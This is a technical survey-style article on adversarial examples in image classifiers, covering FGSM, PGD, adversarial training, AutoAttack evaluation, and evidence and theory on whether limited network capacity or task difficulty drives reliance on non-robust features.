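# Limited network capacity and task difficulty as causes of reliance on non-robust features

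## Robust features, non-robust features and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Neural networks that classify ordinary images accurately tend to fail badly on such inputs, partly because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. It is less clear why they rely on these patterns. One hypothesis is that a network can't learn enough of the more robust patterns, either because the network is too small or because those patterns are too hard to learn.

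The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and nudged its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same. GoogLeNet, the image classifier under attack, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", the labels that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, give in their survey of the field. To choose the direction of each nudge, Goodfellow and his co-authors used a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

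$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the training loss, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make. It limits the change to any single pixel in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the Euclidean length of the whole change in the $\ell_2$ norm.

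Such small perturbations can change a model's output substantially because their effects add up across inputs. Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\varepsilon$.

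### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea of a brittle pattern into a definition. They consider two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and call any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

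$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is a robust feature (formally, $\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$) if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on unchanged inputs, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

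For a linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the second expression has a closed form. The worst change lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the correlation under attack is $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. Whether a feature is robust always depends on the budget and the norm. For example, if the clean correlation is 0.5 and the absolute weights sum to 10, the feature is robust at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, where its correlation under attack is 0.3, but non-robust at $\varepsilon = 0.08$, where the correlation falls to −0.3.

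In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Standard training, meaning training on unchanged inputs, lowers a loss that depends only on how well the weighted features correlate with the label. This loss does not distinguish robust features from brittle ones, so a faint texture that predicts "cat" counts as much as a pair of ears if it predicts equally well. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "useful and non-robust" features is somewhat looser than the intuition behind it, because the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless brittle one can also qualify. Their experiments, described below, rule out the possibility that the features their networks learned were merely such sums.

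### Adversarial training

If the standard loss is blind to robustness, the obvious remedy is to change the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the new objective as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most, which is exactly the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this worst case costs little. Since an attacker can make any non-robust feature count against the true label, training on this objective discourages the network from leaning on such features. (Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, applies a similar min-max idea to the weights in place of the inputs.)

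Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to many small FGSM steps in a loop:

1. Start from the clean image plus a random shift that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
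4. Pull back to the limit any pixel that now lies further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

Adversarial training runs the PGD loop inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch, it attacks the images using the current weights, computes the loss on the attacked images and updates the weights to lower that loss. Each batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed since the last one.

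Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Its clean accuracy, the share of unchanged test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% with 20-step PGD. A large gain in robustness with some loss of clean accuracy recurs throughout the literature.

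### Why evaluation needs more than PGD

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack used to measure it may miss some adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues had reason to trust PGD. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

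PGD can overestimate robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common causes, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The step size must be chosen by hand and strongly affects the result. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, causes trouble when a network puts almost all its probability on the right class. Its gradient then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy still had 79.67% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, which would make the defence look nearly perfect. Stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

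Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step size when progress stalls, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Because there are no settings to tune, results from different papers become comparable.

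When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. Adversarial training held up much better than most other defenses. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack is not definitive either, and its creators proposed it as a minimal test. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used an algorithm to assemble the set of attacks and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. AutoAttack is still common, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because it has fixed settings, convergence checks and varied attacks. Small differences in robust accuracy are somewhat doubtful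 when a study reports only PGD results.

### Separating the two kinds of feature

To test whether real networks use non-robust features enough to matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues edited the training data and left the training procedure unchanged.

Their first construction keeps only the robust features. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and treated the activations in its second-to-last layer as robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until its activations in that layer matched those of $x$. They gave the altered image the label of $x$. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever remained of it was unrelated to this label. They ran standard training on the new set and tested the resulting network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with and without adversarial attacks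 measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. As a control, they repeated the construction with the activations of a standard network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
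| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row reached 48.20% accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget without training on any attacked images, compared with 4.49% for standard training on the original images. Ordinary training can evidently find robust features when little else predicts the label. The figures predate AutoAttack, but Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second loss function, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. Adversarial training is still much more robust. They attribute the gap partly to overfitting and partly to the difference between rebuilt and natural images.

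The second construction does the reverse. For each image, they chose a target class $t$, ran PGD within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 until a standard network classified the image as $t$, and stored the altered image with the label $t$. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "frog", for example. A new network trained on this set can classify ordinary test images correctly only by using features that the small perturbations added.

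With targets drawn at random, the new network reached 63.3% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of this accuracy can come from faint robust cues in the perturbations. A linear model restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% when trained on the same data.

The other version of the dataset avoids this problem by always using the next class in the list as the target, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". In training, both the visible dog and the invisible frog pattern predict the label "frog". A network that has learned to label dog shapes "frog" will get ordinary test images wrong, while one that has learned the brittle frog pattern will get them right. The trained network gave the true label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on only 16.2%. Goh's robust linear features scored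 6.81% on this version, below chance, so leakage can't explain the result. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the set with a robust network, whose decisions small perturbations rarely change, the network trained on it gave the true label on 5.8% of test images and the shifted label on 65.5%.

So networks learn non-robust features even when the data also contains robust features that predict the label. This bears on any account in which networks use non-robust features only because robust ones are missing. However, the experiment somewhat favored non-robust features, because PGD had strengthened the non-robust pattern in each image until a standard network classified the image by it with high confidence. Natural photographs haven't been altered in this way.

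Not every adversarial example works by flipping a useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and added that they had never meant to blame the dataset alone. They wrote that some brittle features that generalise well might be learnable only by certain architectures.

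### Capacity

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent with some setting of its weights. Robustness requires a classifier to keep its output constant around each training point while still giving different points different outputs. A linear classifier has too little capacity to do this, but deep networks can. Goodfellow and colleagues point to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, given enough hidden units. The theorem doesn't establish how many units a particular task needs or whether training will find the right weights.

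One formal measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is roughly the number of input dimensions. Engstrom and colleagues note that for neural networks it can exceed the size of the training set. This is only weak evidence that a network has enough capacity to be robust, because fitting any labels to a fixed set of points requires much less capacity than keeping those labels constant in a ball around each point.

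In practice, researchers vary width (units or filters per layer), depth (number of layers) or the total number of parameters. The parameter count is only a proxy for capacity. Ten linear layers stacked with no nonlinearities between them have roughly ten times as many parameters as one, but can still represent only linear functions. Training also matters. In the table above, the same ResNet-50 architecture has 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 after standard training and 70.90% after training on attacked images.

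Effective capacity is the part of the range of functions a network can represent that a given training procedure uses. The length of training can change what a network of fixed size learns. In robust overfitting, for example, robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while it still rises on the training images. Widening a network increases the range of functions it could represent, but whether training comes close to using that full range has to be checked separately.

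## The hypothesis and what it predicts

Engineers who have few labelled images often fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, meaning that they continue training it on their own images. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, found that the fine-tuned network can be much less robust to adversarial attack than one trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 and one trained from scratch had almost the same clean accuracy, 95.5% and 95.4%. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a very small budget, accuracy fell to 1.3% for the fine-tuned network and 57.3% for the one trained from scratch.

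The non-robust features seemed to come from pre-training on ImageNet. A single perturbation built to fool the pre-trained network on most images also fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on networks trained from scratch. To explain why the ImageNet network had learned such features, Zhang, Sang and colleagues hypothesised that a network can use both robust and non-robust features but relies more on non-robust ones "when the model capacity is too limited or the source task is too difficult".

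### Two kinds of shortage

Their sentence joins two claims, and either could be true without the other:

- Capacity: no setting of the weights gives a network of this size enough robust features to classify the training images well.
- Difficulty: such a setting exists, but training does not find it with the data and the number of steps available.

Task difficulty limits a network's effective capacity. A larger network directly addresses a lack of capacity. It may or may not help with difficulty, where longer training or a better training procedure could work just as well.

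In both cases, training uses brittle features to lower the loss that remains after the robust features are used. For example, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the label times the network's output. Its slope has size $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and less than 0.007 at a margin of 5. Images that the robust features already classify with a wide margin therefore have almost no influence on the weights. Images with a margin near 0 have much more, so training adds weight to any brittle feature that predicts their labels.

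### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented an artificial task in which all of this can be calculated. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, use a version with one robust coordinate and $n$ brittle ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

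$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{n+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive mean (in the FGSM formula it was the perturbation). A small change can't alter the sign of $x_1$, so this coordinate is robust. Each of the others is mostly noise and only weakly correlated with the label, and an attacker can easily reverse that correlation. Together they predict the label very well, because the noise averages out.

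A linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that the best such classifier gives every brittle coordinate the same weight, so that weight can be set to 1, which leaves only the weight $w$ on $x_1$ to find. By symmetry it is enough to consider $y = +1$. The brittle coordinates then add up to a Gaussian variable with mean $n\eta$ and variance $n$. The classifier is right if this sum exceeds $-w$ when $x_1$ is correct, or $w$ when $x_1$ is wrong. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, its accuracy is

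$$u(w) = p\,\Phi\left(\frac{n\eta + w}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\left(\frac{n\eta - w}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$p\,e^{-(w+n\eta)^2/2n} = (1-p)\,e^{-(w-n\eta)^2/2n}$$

Taking logarithms, the squared terms cancel and $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\eta w$ remains. The ratio of the robust weight to the total brittle weight is therefore

$$W_R = \frac{w}{n} = \frac{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}{2n\eta}$$

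This is the solution for standard training. Its numerator is the evidence about the label that $x_1$ provides, measured in log-odds, and $2\eta$ is the evidence in each unit of a brittle coordinate. The classifier weighs the coordinates as Bayes' rule prescribes, so no network of any size can have higher clean accuracy on this task. Zhang, He and colleagues also solve the task for adversarial training and for SAM, and both methods raise the ratio.

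Suppose that $p$ measures how well a network has learned the robust feature. This extends the paper, where $p$ is a fixed property of the data. If the network is too small or the feature is too hard for it to learn, it might detect the feature correctly 70% of the time, while a better network would do so 95% of the time. The table shows the effect for $n = 100$ and $\eta = 0.2$, using figures calculated from the formulas above rather than published results. In the last column, an attacker shifts every brittle coordinate by 0.4 against the label, which changes each coordinate's mean from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$.

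| Accuracy of the robust feature, p | Robust weight ÷ total brittle weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.173 | 99.95% | 39.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 99.19% | 9.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.021 | 97.95% | 3.0% |
| 0.50 (no information) | 0 | 97.72% | 2.3% |

When $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.70, clean accuracy drops by little more than one percentage point, because the brittle coordinates alone already give 97.7%. Accuracy after the shift drops by more than two thirds. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy would hardly notice that the network had lost most of its robust feature. (The attack leaves $x_1$ alone, as in the proofs by Zhang, He and colleagues. If the attacker may also move $x_1$ by 0.4, the 9.8% and 3.0% become about 5.7% and 2.5%.)

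The top row doesn't fit the hypothesis well. In that row, a classifier that used only the robust feature would be 99.9% accurate both before and after the shift. Standard training still gives the brittle coordinates almost six times as much total weight as the robust feature, which raises clean accuracy by 0.05 points and lowers accuracy after the shift to 39.2%. In this task, a shortage of robust features increases reliance on brittle ones, but the reliance occurs even without a shortage.

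Tsipras and colleagues proved a more general limit. If an attacker can move every coordinate by $2\eta$ or more, any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit depends only on the data distribution, so a larger network or an infinite training set can't remove it.

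The example also assumes, as the capacity claim must, that a small network weakens the robust feature but still represents the brittle ones at full strength. If it weakens both, the balance can shift toward the robust feature. For example, if $\eta$ fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and $p$ fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the ratio would rise from 0.074 to 0.085. So limited capacity increases reliance on brittle features only if robust features take up more capacity than brittle ones.

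### Predictions and what would count against them

If limited capacity causes networks to rely on non-robust features, larger networks should rely on them less than smaller ones trained the same way on the same data. Zhang, Sang and colleagues took five networks pre-trained on ImageNet, from ResNet-18 (43 MB) to WideResNet-101-2 (477 MB), fine-tuned them on seven datasets and averaged the results. Between the smallest network and the largest, clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.0%, and accuracy under attack rose from 16.7% to 29.6%. The share of clean accuracy lost to the attack fell steadily, from 81.5% to 69.1%. This fits the hypothesis, though even the largest network lost more than two thirds of its accuracy.

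This is indirect evidence, because the comparison measures robustness after fine-tuning, not which features the networks use. Some adversarial examples, like Nakkiran's, exploit no useful feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these "adversarial bugs" as a separate class. A larger network could therefore become more robust by having fewer bugs while using brittle features as much as before.

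If reliance on non-robust features stays flat or grows as networks get larger, that would count against the capacity claim. A single flat comparison would be weak evidence, since both networks might already be large enough or both might still be too small. A network that provably can represent a robust classifier but still learns a non-robust one would be much stronger evidence.

The difficulty claim predicts that reliance on non-robust features will rise if the robust features become harder to learn and nothing else changes. To vary difficulty, Zhang, Sang and colleagues pre-trained networks on either CIFAR-10 or a selection of ImageNet animals, each with 50,000 images in ten classes. They treated the ImageNet animals as the harder task because solving it requires more of the information in the images. When they fine-tuned the networks to recognise pets, the attack removed 77.6% of clean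 accuracy after pre-training on ImageNet animals and 57.9% after pre-training on CIFAR-10. On NICO, another dataset that includes animals, the figures were 53.1% and 38.6%.

The direction of this result fits the hypothesis, but the two sets differ in more than difficulty. CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the network first trained on them was 13 points less accurate on clean pictures of pets. The same group's result on an easy task is more suggestive. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on noisy images of the 26 letters kept 95.7% accuracy under an attack that cut its CIFAR-10 counterpart to 1.1%. Standard training can evidently produce a robust network when the robust features are simple enough. But the letter images may contain few non-robust features worth learning.

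A proper test of the difficulty claim would have to control robust and non-robust features separately. It would count against the claim if networks ignored an easy robust feature as readily as a hard one, or if making the robust feature harder did not change how much weight networks gave it.

The hypothesis also predicts that large networks can robustly learn some training examples that small ones cannot. For example, a photograph of a cat in an odd pose may contain robust evidence that only a large network can extract, while a small one can find only brittle cues. If networks of every size failed on the same examples, or if larger networks improved equally on all examples, limited capacity would explain little about which examples fail.

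Robust accuracy on the training set isn't enough to test this, because a network can memorise training images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) assumes that a hard example contains only non-robust features and "memorization features", which work like robust features during training but like non-robust ones on unseen data. The paper bases this modelling assumption on its observation that networks learn hard examples through memorisation. A larger network may therefore fit more attacked training images because it can memorise more of them. A gain that carried over to unseen images of the same kind would be better evidence that the network had found robust features.

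Finally, the hypothesis predicts what happens when training penalises brittle features, as adversarial training does. If the network has too few robust features to replace them, its loss should stay high even on the training images, or it should find another easy cue that the attack can't reverse. It would count against the hypothesis if a network of the same size switched to robust features and fitted the training images as well as before. That would mean a network of that size could already learn those features, so a shortage of them couldn't explain why standard training left them unused.

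A fall in clean accuracy is not enough to confirm this prediction, because the data alone can cause one. In the toy task with $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only the robust coordinate is right 95% of the time, and one that uses every coordinate is right 99.2% of the time. No network can close that gap, whereas a gap caused by limited capacity should shrink as the network grows.

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, found signs of a new shortcut. In one test they replaced images with uniform patches of each image's average colour, and in another they drew thin coloured frames around intact images. They concluded that adversarially trained networks are biased towards colour, and that a frame that wouldn't mislead a person can badly reduce their accuracy. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can't change average colour much, because changing every pixel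 by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the average by at most $\varepsilon$. A network might use colour for that reason alone, even when other robust features are available, so the bias doesn't prove a shortage of them.

Carletti and colleagues also found that the internal channels of adversarially trained networks duplicate each other more than those of standard networks. They grouped channels whose activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 and counted each group as one effective channel. By this count, the robust networks had fewer effective channels than standard networks of the same architecture. Adversarial training may therefore reduce the capacity a network uses while giving it a harder task. This complicates any experiment that treats the size of a network's architecture as its capacity.

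### Rival causes

Networks may rely on brittle features simply because those features are useful. Ilyas and his co-authors supported this account with their relabelled datasets, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to medical images. On this account, a network with ample capacity and easy robust features will still use brittle ones as long as they add any accuracy, as in the top row of the table. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks will remain vulnerable unless something in training explicitly discourages these features. The usefulness and shortage accounts are compatible, and both causes are present in the toy task. They differ on whether reliance will level off at a substantial amount once the network is large and the robust features are easy.

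Training may also steer a network away from a robust solution that it could represent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved this for networks with one hidden layer. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, whose centres all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and point in nearly perpendicular directions. One such network can classify these data so robustly that an attacker needs an $\ell_2$ perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$ to change its answer on a typical test example. Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a different network once it has fitted the training data closely enough. That network also classifies new examples accurately, but a much smaller perturbation can change its answer. The result holds for networks of any width. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022)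 had shown something similar for attacks on the training points.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent makes each hidden unit in such networks learn an average of many cluster centres, whereas a robust network devotes a separate hidden unit to each cluster. A simplified linear version shows why averaging is fragile. Its weight vector is the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, this vector has length $\sqrt{kd}$, and an example at the centre of a positive cluster gets a score of $d$. A perturbation directly against the vector lowers the score by $\sqrt{kd}$ per unit of length, so one of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ brings it to zero. With 100 clusters, that is a tenth of $\sqrt{d}$. Such a small perturbation is enough because it moves the example slightly away from every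 positive centre and slightly towards every negative one.

These proofs count against the capacity claim, at least for clustered data and shallow networks, because a robust solution exists and extra width doesn't lead training to it. Whether they also count against the difficulty claim depends on what "too hard to learn" means. Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns the clusters separately if each cluster has its own label in training, and that the resulting classifier has the best achievable order of robustness. It would therefore be misleading to call the robust features too difficult, since the network could learn them but didn't need to keep them apart to fit the coarse labels.

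Other cases are less clear. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that use only the simplest predictive feature in their data. The more complex features may be too difficult to learn, or training may just be biased toward the simplest one. Removing the simplest feature would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the network then learns a complex feature easily, difficulty was not the obstacle.

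A third rival to the hypothesis is a lack of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that even in a simple model of the data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. This gap exists for any training algorithm and any type of model, so a larger network can't remove it. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, notes that the size of the gap varies with the data distribution.

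More data won't always help, however. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that with few examples, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. Attacking the training images as well as the test images helps separate a lack of data from limited capacity or task difficulty. If a network withstands attacks on its training images but fails on new ones, it had enough capacity to fit its training set robustly, so the problem is more likely too little data. If it fails on the training images too, even after adversarial training, limited capacity or task difficulty is the better explanation.

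## What theory says about network size and robust classification

The capacity claim requires at least one task that a small classifier can solve accurately but not robustly, while a larger one can do both. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed several. He assumed that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly, and gave three reasons why training might not produce one: compared with an ordinary classifier, a robust one might take more data to learn, take more computation to learn, or have to be more complex. His examples show that the need for complexity can be enough by itself to prevent robustness, however much data and computation are available.

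### Accurate but too simple to be robust

In Nakkiran's first task, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the input's $d$ coordinates independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which predict the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Suppose $d$ is 40,000 and all the weights are 1. For $y = +1$, the sum has a mean of $0.02d = 800$ (the paper has $0.01d$, a slip that doesn't affect the argument) and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is wrong for about one in 30,000 inputs. Random noise of up to 0.5 in each coordinate makes little difference, because it averages out. But an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can move every coordinate by 0.5 against the label, which lowers the sum by 20,000.

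Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The average score is at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute weights, and an attack lowers it by $\varepsilon$ times the same sum, so any budget above 0.02 pushes it below zero. A classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands the attack, since a change of 0.5 can't flip the sign of ±1, but it is right only 51% of the time. With three equally weighted coordinates, clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but accuracy under attack falls to 13.3% because the attack succeeds unless all three are correct.

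A slightly more complex classifier escapes this trade-off. It rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding them up, which undoes the attack completely. A neural network can do the rounding with two ReLU units per coordinate (a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise):

$$\mathrm{round}(x_i) = \max(0,\, 2x_i+1) - \max(0,\, 2x_i-1) - 1$$

In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, every classifier faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness because of the data. In Nakkiran's task, only linear classifiers face this trade-off. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may also come from the classifiers used.

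Rounding takes little computation, so he gives a second task in which robustness takes far more. The input is a string $z$ of random bits plus one extra coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that takes exponential time to compute. A classifier can get perfect clean accuracy by reading the extra coordinate, but an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can erase that coordinate, and the classifier then has to compute $g$ from the bits. Under this attack, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time is wrong on almost half of inputs.

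These tasks show that the capacity claim can be true, but not that it is true of photographs. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to appear in nature and suggests that a function too hard for networks of a particular size would be more realistic.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) give a more general bound in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a function's output can change per unit of $\ell_2$ distance between inputs. If a classifier's score on an image is 1 and its decision flips at 0, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least $1/L$, so a small $L$ guarantees robustness.

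Their theorem applies to a family of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters and $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability, any function in the family whose mean squared training error lies $\kappa$ below $\sigma^2$ satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

$$L \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

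Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but a smooth fit, with the Lipschitz constant $L$ bounded by a fixed constant, takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension. With $p$ parameters, the lower bound on $L$ scales as $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is 28 when $p = n$ and $d = 784$.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that in high dimension $d$, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property. If a single function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ is chosen independently of the data, the probability that it fits $n$ random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Among $N$ such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large. In this argument, networks with $p$ parameters of bounded size can be treated as a family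 of $N$ functions, with $\log N$ about $p$. A network with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ is therefore very unlikely to fit the labels unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real datasets, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but the images fill only a small part of pixel space, so they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about $2 \times 10^5$ parameters and was still rising at $3 \times 10^6$. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robustly trained networks of the time. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were too small.

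The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assume this dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, but they also cite a published estimate of about 40. With $1.4 \times 10^7$ images, the lower estimate would require only $5.6 \times 10^8$ parameters, which networks already had. They warn, however, that data spread over a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension. The theorem also concerns training error and $\ell_2$ distance, while the MNIST experiments measured test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

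Each of the theorem's assumptions matters:

- Label noise: without it, the family might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly, and no lower bound on size would follow. A network that stops training at the noise level also escapes the bound.
- Bounded weights: Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two layers the restriction matters less. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that ReLU networks obey it up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit needs roughly one hidden unit per training example.
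- Isoperimetry: *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption. According to Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, the bound for bounded data and weights then weakens to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. A smooth fit would be guaranteed to need only about $n$ parameters.

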